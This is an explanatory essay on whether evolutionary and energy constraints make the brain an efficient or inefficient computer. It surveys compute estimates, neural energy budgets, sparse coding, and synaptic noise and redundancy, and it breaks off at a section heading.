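# Evolutionary and physical constraints on the brain, and whether they make it an efficient or inefficient computer

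## What does it mean to call a brain an efficient or inefficient computer?

The human brain takes in signals from the senses, stores and transforms information, and controls the body. Scientists have compared it with electronic computers since those were first built, because both turn inputs into outputs through physical steps whose number, duration and energy use can be measured. Unlike a chip, the brain evolved by natural selection, is made of living cells, and has to grow from an embryo and run on food. Some people expect that a machine without these constraints could do the same work with far less computation. Others expect that selection, working under them for hundreds of millions of years, arrived at methods that engineers will find hard to match.

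### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A typical neuron collects signals on its dendrites, which branch from the cell body, and sends signals out along a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride different inside and outside, which gives the membrane a voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. To a first approximation, a neuron fires either a full spike or none.

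The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the axon's tip and can trigger the release of chemicals, which cross a very narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron. This slightly raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight.

Synaptic weights change with use, and researchers think lasting changes of this kind underlie learning and memory. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual models. In Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In a version called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires after.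 Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, use a simplified form of the same scheme, in which simple units add up weighted inputs and training adjusts the weights.

The basic quantities are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion, and that the one other comparable study he found, of five elderly women, suggests 61 to 73 billion. A round 1e11 (a 1 followed by eleven zeros) is precise enough here, because the other figures are even less certain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, allows 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to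 1e15 in all. The report draws on conversations with more than thirty experts.

Firing rates matter just as much and are harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average near that. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, averaged only 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overstate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rates gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

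The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. That is little power for a computer, but it is a large share of an animal's energy. According to *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach*, the brain uses 20% of the body's energy while making up 2% of its weight.

### Five measures of efficiency

We need to specify a measure of efficiency before we can argue about whether the brain is efficient. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), one of the fullest defences of the view that the brain is near-optimal, starts by separating several measures. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

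Three of the measures describe hardware: operations per joule of energy, operations per unit of volume, and speed, which covers both operations per second and the delay before an answer arrives. A system can score well on all three and still use more operations than a task requires, so another measure is how many operations it needs to complete a given task, which depends on its method. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, and "compute" is the general word for operations used. The last measure is sample efficiency, which is how much experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training, whereas Cannell estimates that a human professional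 plays about 40,000 to reach the top level.

A brain can perform many operations per joule and still be an inefficient way to do a particular task. Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper. The school method needs 64 single-digit multiplications and a similar number of additions. On the figures above, the person's brain uses about 6,000 joules in that time, and between 3e15 and 3e17 spikes arrive at its synapses. If each arrival counts as an operation, the brain performs 5e11 to 5e13 operations per joule. A V100, a graphics chip common in AI work when Carlsmith wrote, manages roughly 3e11 at full load, and newer chips do several times better. By this measure, the brain is comparable to the V100 or better. But it uses thousands of trillions of synaptic events on a multiplication that needs fewer than two hundred elementary steps. A pocket calculator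 does the same multiplication at once on the power from a small solar cell.

Most of that activity served other functions, such as seeing, sitting upright and breathing, but even if only a thousandth of it served the arithmetic, the excess is still enormous. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the case for inefficiency at multiplying large numbers is "quite strong" and limits his own argument to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. That limit is reasonable, but it also means that a claim that the brain is efficient is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the unit of measurement.

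Whether a given measure of efficiency matters also depends on where the computer gets its energy. In the discussion of a LessWrong post titled *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, one reader remarks that a machine drawing 10,000 times the brain's power to run a brain-like algorithm would still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. An animal whose brain drew that much power would have to get the 200 kilowatts from food.

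### The constraints, and a baseline for compute

Carlsmith lists six constraints that evolution faced and that human designers largely escape:

- The brain has to fit in a skull, in about 1,350 cubic centimetres. A data centre can fill a field.
- It has to run on the energy that an animal can find and digest.
- It has to grow from the inside, and maintain itself while in use. Chips come out of factories, which build them with external tools.
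- Its plan has to fit in a genome of about 3 billion letters, which is at most about a gigabyte and far too little to specify 1e14 synapses one by one.
- Its parts are slow and unreliable. A chip ticks about a billion times a second, and a spike that reaches a synapse quite often fails to release any chemical at all.
- Evolution cannot scrap the design and start again. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animals seem to be stuck with chemical signalling, whose basic mechanism is already visible in bacteria.

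Carlsmith gives the list as one reason to suspect that his own estimate of the brain's compute is too high. That estimate, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is a sensible baseline. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each of the 1e13 to 1e15 spikes that arrive at synapses every second, and checked that simple models of firing and of learning fit within the same bounds. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

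Other estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), often because they measure different things. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation arrived at 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOPS for three levels of detail. Those figures are for reproducing a brain's inner workings. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to do what a brain does by any means, which may allow much of the biology to be left out. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and estimated less than 1e15 FLOPS.

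Counting parts is a risky way to measure the computing power of a machine that nobody understands. Carlsmith gives the example of a V100 chip, which has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 it delivers. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. But synapses could also do more than simple models allow. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed an artificial network using about 2e10 FLOP/s to reproduce one detailed simulated neuron, which would scale to 2e21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, though they thought a smaller network would probably suffice.

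### Two opposite inferences

One could infer from these constraints that the brain leaves a lot of room for improvement. Its design had to meet demands unrelated to seeing, planning or speaking, and the best design that meets extra demands can at most equal the best design without them. Engineers can drop those demands and use fast, reliable parts, use more energy, store designs far larger than a genome and throw away a bad idea entirely. Carlsmith suggests that once people understand the principles behind the brain's organisation, much of what it does, even internally, may be comparatively easy for computers. On this view, the 1e13 to 1e17 range includes a lot of computation that works around biological constraints.

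The same constraints can suggest instead that the brain is efficient. An animal with a wasteful brain needs more food, so selection has long favoured animals that got more behaviour out of each calorie. Carlsmith presents this argument too, noting that one might expect evolution to have exploited every available mechanism, including ones that neuroscience has not yet noticed. For a precedent elsewhere in the cell, he cites a 2017 study by Christopher Kempes and colleagues, who found that the machinery that assembles proteins uses several orders of magnitude less energy per operation than the best supercomputers, and comes within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing information.

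In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) observe that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use, and they look for biological principles that machines could copy. An article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter suggests one such principle, tolerance of noise. Digital computers use a lot of energy making sure that a 0 is never mistaken for a 1, and algorithms that tolerate noise, as the brain's seem to, could save much of it.

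Neither conclusion follows from the list of constraints alone, because a constraint can either raise or lower the amount of compute a brain uses. Unreliable parts plausibly raise it, since a brain may need many neurons to do what one perfect component could. Scarce energy lowers it, since every spike uses energy and a brain can save energy by firing less often. The evidence just quoted for the second inference is also nearly all about energy. The fact that protein synthesis uses close to the physical minimum of energy per operation has no bearing on how many operations it takes to recognise a face.

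### Best under the constraints, best for the task

Much of the disagreement eases once one separates two standards that the word "optimal" runs together. A brain might be the best possible design given a skull, 20 watts, a genome and a body plan inherited from fish. Or it might be the best possible design for the task, whatever anyone builds it from. Fix one task and one measure of cost, say FLOPs. Let B be what the brain spends, C the least that any design could spend under evolution's constraints, and T the least that any physically possible design could spend. Then

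B / T = (B / C) × (C / T),

and neither factor on the right can be smaller than 1. B / C is the waste that selection left in place. C / T is the price of the constraints. With invented numbers, a brain could have B / C = 2 and C / T = 500: an excellent piece of evolutionary design, and still a thousand times more expensive than it needs to be.

Evidence that the brain is close to its constrained best therefore does not settle C / T. Cannell's main conclusion is that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be under explicit constraints: a 10-watt budget, a limit on cooling, and a lifetime's training data of around 10 billion moments of experience. He also argues about the brain's methods, pointing out that people recognise complex images within about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen sequential steps of neural processing. This is good evidence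 of short delay but weaker evidence about the total number of operations, because a circuit only a dozen steps deep can still perform an enormous number of operations in parallel.

Another reason not to apply results about energy to compute is that selection acts on the number of operations only indirectly, through effects such as how much food an animal needs, how heavy its head is and how long it takes to move. Where operations use very little energy, as they seem to at synapses, selection only weakly favours using fewer of them. A brain could therefore be very energy-efficient partly because it uses many low-energy operations for each task.

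Carlsmith compares the brain to a brick bridge. Someone who knows of only that one bridge can count its bricks to learn how many are enough to build one, but not the fewest that would do. Likewise, the brain strictly gives only an upper bound on T. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, thought there should be at least some tasks that use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs by nearly the most efficient method possible. For those tasks, B / T would be close to 1, and a machine would need about as much compute as the brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

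## How does a small energy supply shape what neurons do?

Most of the energy that the brain uses for signalling goes into pumping sodium out of cells. Sodium is more concentrated outside a resting neuron than inside, so it flows in whenever transmitter, the chemical that crosses a synapse, opens the receiving neuron's channels. A spike lets in more sodium all along the axon, and a little leaks in even when the neuron is silent. The inflow needs no energy because the concentration difference drives it, but the cell must then use energy to pump the sodium back out. Each cycle of a membrane pump removes three sodium ions and uses one molecule of ATP, which carries usable energy in cells and which brain cells make mainly from glucose. Dividing the number of sodium ions that a signal lets in by three therefore gives the number of ATP molecules needed to remove them.

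### Where the ATP goes

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated that spikes used 47% of signalling energy in rodents, more than any other process. That estimate depended on a measurement from the giant axon of the squid. During a spike, sodium flows into the cell and potassium flows out, and the two flows partly cancel when they overlap. The cell then has to admit extra sodium to get the same change in voltage, and in the squid this quadruples the sodium needed. Later recordings from mammals showed much less overlap, and the main excitatory neurons of the cortex let in only 24% more sodium than the theoretical minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised the earlier budget with this figure, and spikes were no longer the largest use of signalling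 energy.

| Share of signalling energy, rodent cortex | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Currents at receiving synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% |
| The rest, mainly releasing and recycling transmitter | about 6% | 9% |

The revised budget is still an estimate. It assumes an average of 4 spikes a second and treats every cortical neuron as excitatory, although only about 90% are. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, such budgets may also underestimate the energy needed to recycle the small packets that hold transmitter.

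The brain uses energy for upkeep as well as signalling. Estimates of upkeep's share range from 25% in rodent grey matter to 50% for the whole brain. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one upkeep process at a time in brain slices from young rats and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%.

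The split also varies between brain regions. In the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, Howarth and colleagues attribute 54% of signalling energy to maintaining resting potentials, which keep neurons ready to fire. This share is high because the cerebellum has a huge number of tiny granule cells, each with an axon about 4.5 millimetres long that must constantly pump ions whether or not it carries a spike. The large Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellum's output, use only 15%, and doubling their firing rate would raise the region's consumption by 8%.

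### How few neurons can fire at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, applied the rodent method to the human cortex, where he estimated that the average neuron has 17,500 synaptic contacts. One spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, slightly more than half of them for the currents it causes in other neurons. The cortex's glucose consumption yields about 3.4e21 ATP a minute. Half of that goes to processes other than pumping sodium and potassium, and resting potentials use about three quarters of the remainder. This leaves 3.9e20 ATP a minute for the ion flows that spikes cause. Shared among 19 billion neurons, it supports an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one every six seconds.

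Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster than this, so at any moment most others must be nearly silent. Lennie defined a strong signal as 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds. By that definition, the cortex can support strong signals in 1 neuron in 312, and only if all the others are silent.

When Lennie set several uncertain values at once so that each spike needed less energy, his estimate of the average firing rate rose only to 0.94 spikes a second. His best estimate also relied on the squid figure, and correcting that figure as Howarth and colleagues did would raise the estimate to about 0.23 spikes a second, or roughly 1 strongly active neuron in 220. Brain scans provide a separate check. They show that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% between darkness and a rich, flickering image. Lennie calculated that this increase could support strong activity in between 1 in 63 and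 1 in 25 of the neurons there, and the visual cortex is one of the brain's busiest areas. Because the brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, he suggested that attention is partly a way of sharing out scarce energy.

### Computing and communicating

The same figures give a rough idea of how much energy goes into computing and how much into moving signals around. In Lennie's estimate, the cortex uses 44% of the brain's glucose, or about 9 of the 20 watts. Only a little over 1 watt of this goes to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

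How the brain's energy divides between computing and communicating depends on how the two are defined. If computing means the currents through which a neuron adds up its inputs, and communicating means carrying spikes along axons and releasing transmitter, then the two account for similar shares of the energy used by a single spike, at 52% and 42%. But axons also need energy between spikes. In Lennie's average cell, the axon has more than three times as much membrane as the dendrites, and energy use at rest rises with membrane area. If communication includes the energy that keeps axons ready, it takes about 2.4 watts, compared with roughly 0.65 watts for the synaptic currents. Lennie left out the long insulated fibres that connect distant areas, so the true ratio of communication to computing must be higher. Under any of these definitions, the brain uses far less than 20 watts to add up inputs.

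### Bits per joule

An energy budget shows how much energy signals use, but not how much information they carry. Neuroscientists measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Dividing the bits a neuron transmits by the energy it uses gives its efficiency in bits per joule, or bits per ATP molecule.

Bits become more expensive as a channel is driven harder. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that a signal of power P in random noise of power N can carry at most

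I = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

bits per measurement. Rearranged, this gives P/N = 2^(2I) − 1. One bit needs a signal 3 times as powerful as the noise, two bits need 15 times, three need 63 and four need 255. The power per bit therefore climbs from 3 to 7.5, 21 and 64. On this formula alone, the most economical channel would be one that says almost nothing. Real neurons also have costs that they pay whether or not they signal, and a threshold that very weak inputs never reach, so the best ratio lies at some moderate strength.

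In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) looked for that point in slices of rat brain. They studied the synapse where axons from the eye meet relay neurons in the thalamus, which pass visual signals to the cortex. They stimulated the axons with spike trains that retinal cells had produced in response to films of natural scenes. The input carried 94 bits of information a second. Only 19% of the incoming spikes triggered an outgoing spike, and the output carried 18 bits a second.

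The team then used a computer to inject current into each relay neuron, imitating a synapse with a larger or smaller conductance, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. With larger conductances, the neurons transmitted up to four times as many bits a second. Information flow peaked at 12 times the natural conductance, but the neurons then transmitted less than half as many bits per ATP as they did at the natural value. Bits per ATP peaked at the natural conductance in six of the ten cells, between half and three times that value in three others, and at nine times in the last. On average, the best value was 0.90 times the natural one, which was not significantly different from 1.

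In these measurements, a relay neuron's spike used about 20 million ATP molecules and carried 4.7 bits. That is more than 4 million ATP molecules per bit, not counting the energy used by the synaptic currents that triggered the spike.

The match is impressive, but it depends on which uses of energy are counted. Harris and colleagues counted the energy used for the receiving neuron's currents and spikes, but not for the incoming spikes or the release of transmitter. A larger conductance would not increase the energy use they left out, so including it should favour a somewhat stronger synapse. The slices also lacked the usual input from the cortex, and the team had blocked inhibition, although leaving inhibition in place made little difference.

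*Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* repeated the test one stage further on, where the thalamus meets the visual cortex. Efficiency peaked at the natural conductance there too, as Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, reports. Stone set out to explain why efficiency falls away on either side of the peak. He combined Shannon's formula with earlier evidence that a synapse's signal-to-noise ratio can rise with at most the fifth power of its energy budget. If G is the conductance relative to its natural value, and energy use rises in proportion to G, then

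efficiency ∝ log₂(1 + bG⁵) / G.

When G is small, the fifth power dominates, and strengthening the synapse increases information much faster than energy use. When G is large, the logarithm grows slowly while energy use keeps rising. Stone set b to about 142 so that the peak falls at G = 1, and adjusted nothing else to fit the data. The formula gives 70% of peak efficiency at three times the natural conductance, where Harris and colleagues had measured 73%, and 29% at 12 times, where they had measured 35%. Over the whole 120-fold range, it accounts for 77% of the variation. Because Stone built the position of the peak into the model, the fit supports his account of the curve's shape but does not explain why synapses operate at the peak.

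### Why firing rarely is economical

The same reasoning applies to whole populations of neurons. Suppose that in some short interval each neuron is either silent, using 1 unit of energy, or active, using 100. A population carries the most information, 1 bit per neuron, when half its neurons are active. If only 3.3% are active, each neuron carries about 0.21 bits, but average energy use per neuron falls from 50.5 units to 4.3. The sparse population therefore carries about two and a half times as many bits for the same energy. However, it needs nearly five times as many neurons to carry the same message, so it takes up more space.

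Levy and Baxter worked out this trade-off in 1996. Lennie found that firing 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds takes more than 100 times as much energy as keeping a neuron at rest for that time, which put the best fraction of active neurons at about 3%. For rodents, whose spikes use less energy, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that at most 15% of neurons would be active together. The human cortex doesn't have enough energy to keep even 3% of its neurons active everywhere at once, so whole regions have to stay fairly quiet while others work.

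A network can also save spikes by not signalling what its activity already represents, which neuroscientists call predictive coding. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews similar models, in which a neuron fires only if its spike lowers the sum of the error in representing the input and the energy used for spikes. Input that the network already represents well leaves little error, so it triggers few spikes.

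To isolate the effect of energy, Koren and Panzeri optimised one set of simulated networks for accuracy alone and another for both accuracy and low energy use. Both sets tracked their input about equally well. The accuracy-only networks fired slightly more and much more regularly, with a variance-to-mean ratio of about 0.5 in their spike counts. In the networks also optimised for energy, the ratio was close to 1, roughly what researchers see in the sensory cortex. Some of the apparent disorder in cortical firing may therefore go along with saving energy.

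Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. When mice look at natural images, activity in the visual cortex spreads over many independent patterns, and the variance of the nth largest falls roughly as 1/n. A steeper fall would lose information. In a simplified model, they proved that a shallower fall, with activity spread more evenly, would carry exactly as much information as the observed code, so accuracy alone does not favor the observed code over these busier alternatives. When they added a modest penalty that grows with total activity, the observed code became the best.

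### Hungry mice and practised mice

Theories of this kind would be easier to believe if changing an animal's energy supply changed how its neurons work. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues tested this in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022) by restricting male mice's food for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so the results would reflect long-term scarcity rather than immediate hunger.

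In the visual cortex of the restricted mice, excitatory synaptic currents were 29% smaller, and so was the ATP needed to reverse them. The neurons still fired as often as before because they had become easier to trigger. Their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold, and a given current changed their voltage more. This also let random fluctuations set off more spikes. Neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the restricted mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles.

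The food-restricted mice could still see well enough for most purposes. The researchers could use the mice's neural activity to tell outdoor scenes from views of the home cage as reliably as with well-fed mice, but they were less reliable at telling similar scenes apart. In a water maze where striped patterns marked the way out, the restricted mice did as well as the others when the stripes differed in angle by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5. Ten days of leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body holds, returned the neurons' precision to normal without extra food.

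The effect may be largely confined to males. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (2024), from the same group, found that ATP use in the visual cortex fell by 24% in food-restricted males and by a statistically insignificant 12% in females, whose leptin levels had also dropped much less. A smaller effect in females remains possible. Well-fed males use about 40% more energy on these synaptic currents than restricted males and have finer vision, which is close to a direct demonstration that precision requires energy.

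Experience can also change how much energy a task uses. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, put a fluorescent glucose sensor into the neurons of male mice and recorded its signal through an optical fibre while the animals moved about. A dip in the signal means neurons are burning glucose faster than it comes in. As mice learned a maze, their time to reach a water reward fell from over a minute to under 20 seconds. The dip in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, was deepest on the first run and much shallower afterwards, even after adjusting for the shorter runs. When the researchers blocked the familiar route on the sixteenth run, glucose use in the seven mice rose again.

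A skill that took longer to learn gave a similar result. Over seven sessions, mice learned to reach through a slit for a pellet, and their success rate rose from 20% to 50%. In five mice, the motor cortex used less glucose per successful reach as they improved, while overall neural activity, which the team tracked through calcium, stayed about the same. When the researchers blocked the production of new proteins after the early sessions, learning slowed and glucose use stayed high.

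Xue and colleagues propose that learning in general moves circuits towards ways of doing a task that use less energy. That is possible, but learning itself uses energy, and a mouse on its first run is both finding its way and storing a map. Part of the later drop in energy use may come from no longer storing the map. The groups were also small, and the sensor shows relative changes in glucose, so we cannot calculate from the experiment how many joules a practised reach takes.

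### What scarce energy means for compute

Lennie's figures imply that about 5e13 spikes arrive at synapses in the human cortex each second, within the range of 1e13 to 1e15 that Carlsmith used for the whole brain. If each neuron fired 100 times a second, as some older estimates assumed, the total would be above 3e16, and the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy. Scarce food is a good explanation for why the real number is so low.

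Each synaptic event uses little energy, roughly 140,000 ATP molecules by Lennie's figures, but together these events account for the largest share of the energy the cortex uses for signalling. Selection for lower energy use therefore affects how many events occur, even if it acts only weakly on any one of them. It favours sparse firing, and even synapses that often fail to release transmitter, since a failed release triggers no current. The energy constraint alone therefore gives no reason to think that the brain performs many wasted operations.

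But a brain can use less energy without performing fewer operations. The food-restricted mice saved energy by reducing each synaptic current, and their vision became less precise, while their neurons fired as many spikes as before. An estimate of their visual cortex's compute based on spike counts would therefore not have fallen.

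## What does it cost to compute reliably with unreliable neurons and synapses?

Scarce energy favours weak signals and few spikes, and noise, or random fluctuation, can easily swamp both. A nervous system can still compute accurately by using several noisy parts in place of one perfect one, which is called redundancy. The more redundancy a brain has, the more of its neurons and synapses a machine with reliable parts might do without.

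### Where the noise comes from

Each ion channel in a neuron's membrane is a single molecule that opens and closes at random, and a thin axon has too few channels for the fluctuations to average out. This channel noise shifts the timing of spikes, by a millisecond or so in long thin axons, and limits how thin an axon can usefully be. It rarely stops a spike altogether, even in very thin axons, where fewer than 3% of spikes were lost this way in simulations.

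Synapses are noisier. They release transmitter in packets called vesicles, each holding roughly 2,000 molecules. The packets differ in size and open at different spots, and the molecules drift at random towards a small number of receptors. The response to a release therefore typically varies by more than 20% of its average size. Packets also sometimes open when no spike has arrived. According to *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017), which models a common type of cortical neuron, randomly arriving synaptic input is the largest source of noise, followed by channel noise.

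Not all variation is noise, though. A neuron may respond differently to the same picture because the animal's state has changed, and an efficiently coded message looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code. Researchers still don't know how much of the variation they record is truly random.

### How often synapses fail

The most striking form of noise is the failure of synapses to respond to a spike. The review *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (2020) estimates that, at most synapses, about half of spikes release no transmitter. In *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022) measured release at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus. They gave neurons a protein that glows when it meets glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, then triggered spikes one at a time and watched for flashes. With calcium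 near its natural level, 26% of spikes released transmitter. Quadrupling the calcium raised this to 87%. Neighbouring synapses on the same axon failed independently, which suggests that the spike had reached both and that the release itself had failed.

Synapses in the cortex seem to be more reliable. *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* (2026) found release probabilities of 0.50 per release site in the prefrontal cortex and 0.66 in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. *Synaptotagmin 7 Sculpts Short-Term Plasticity at a High Probability Synapse* (2024) measured 0.78 at synapses between two layers of the cortex. This may be partly because the protein that triggers release in the cortex responds to much lower calcium levels than its counterpart in the rear part of the brain, as Leipzig University's *Synapses in the cerebral cortex are more reliable* (2025) reports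 from experiments on mouse tissue.

A pair of neurons can also be more reliable than any one of the synapses between them. If two neurons share five synapses that each work 26% of the time, all five fail on only 22% of spikes. *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons* (2023) reports that such connections failed 25% of the time in mice and 0% in human tissue removed during surgery. Extra release sites within each synapse, which add redundancy without adding neurons or synapses, may help explain the difference. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) reports about 6 sites per active zone, the patch of membrane where release happens, at one type of human synapse, against 1.6 in rats. If each site worked half the time, a synapse with 6 sites would fail on fewer than 2% of spikes, and one with 1.6 on about a third.

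Carlsmith's count of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second includes spikes that trigger no neurotransmitter release. At the release rate Dürst and colleagues measured, only a quarter of arriving spikes would affect the receiving neuron, so the count could overstate the number of effective events about fourfold. The overstatement would be smaller if human synapses are as reliable as the surgical samples suggest.

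### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much redundancy a machine needs if its parts make random mistakes. Later work on the subject mostly builds on these lectures.

Errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. If a hundred components pass along a yes-or-no message in sequence, and each one flips it 1% of the time, the final message is right 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

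The simplest remedy is to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

For η = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so an error rate of 1 in 100 falls to about 3 in 10,000.

That calculation assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the error rate becomes

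ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is also 0.01, the error rate after the vote is 1.03%, slightly worse than a single copy, because the output cannot be more reliable than the voter. Voting can still stop errors from building up. If every stage takes a vote among three independent copies, the error rate settles near 1.03% instead of climbing towards 50%.

Voting reduces errors only if the voters themselves are reliable enough. Suppose each copy of the message is slightly better than a coin toss, wrong with probability ½ − x, and each voter errs with probability ε. For small x, a vote changes the message's error probability to ½ − 1.5(1 − 2ε)x. The advantage over a coin toss grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. Above that threshold, every vote moves the message closer to pure chance.

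Tripling the machinery for each step quickly becomes impractical, since a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2e76 components. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are active, and no if at most 7% are. After each operation, two more layers of components push the bundle back towards one of these extremes. If components err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions on about 3% of operations, one of 5,000 on roughly 5 in a million, and one of 10,000 on 2 or 3 in ten billion.

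He then considered the human nervous system, assuming 1e13 basic parts, each acting 10 times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This required bundles of about 28,000 wires, or 23,000 after allowing for a redundant brain's smaller number of distinct operations. Accepting a serious error every six months lowered the figure only to 19,000. Each operation also needs three layers of components, so the number of components is multiplied by three times the bundle size.

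Most of this enormous factor comes from the design. If 29 independent copies each err 0.5% of the time, a single perfect vote among them already meets the 10,000-year standard. Von Neumann needed a thousand times as many because his correcting parts were as faulty as everything else and had only two inputs each. Real neurons have thousands, and more inputs make a vote more robust. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives the threshold for a majority vote with 2n + 1 inputs, when n is large, as

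½(1 − √(π/4n)).

With 10,001 inputs, the threshold is about 49%, against 1.07% for von Neumann's bundles.

Von Neumann doubted that the brain works like his machine. The brain seemed to him less rigidly organised than his bundles, and it seemed to take far fewer steps between input and output than a computer would. Its nerves also seemed to represent quantities by how often they fire. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in real brains.

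### How redundancy grows with the size of the computation

A larger machine has more chances to go wrong, but the redundancy it needs grows slowly with its size. Von Neumann's example of a computer running for 8 hours without error involved 1.4e13 operations and bundles of 14,000. His example of a brain involved about two trillion times as many operations but needed bundles only twice as large. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with showing rigorously that replacing a circuit of N perfect components takes a number of noisy ones proportional to N log N, for a fixed chance of overall failure. They also list improved thresholds, including a rise in the tolerable error rate from 1.07% to 8.9% for the two-input component that von Neumann used, at least in circuits where each component feeds only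 one other.

For storing or sending a message, better codes can outperform plain repetition because each extra bit can protect many others at once. But a computer also has to reach and change individual bits inside the code. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (Krishna and Zémor, 2025) proves that the standard class of linear codes cannot combine a fixed ratio of extra bits, protection against a growing number of errors, and circuits that perform a basic operation on two encoded bits in few steps. A machine that keeps redundancy low may therefore need many more steps.

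If anything similar holds for neurons, their slowness increases the resources needed to compensate for their noise. A brain that recognises an image in about a dozen steps has no time for long correction procedures, so it would have to rely on repetition. Fast electronics could use either method, but chips need little of this kind of redundancy because they spend enough energy on each operation that their transistors rarely err.

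### Averaging over many neurons

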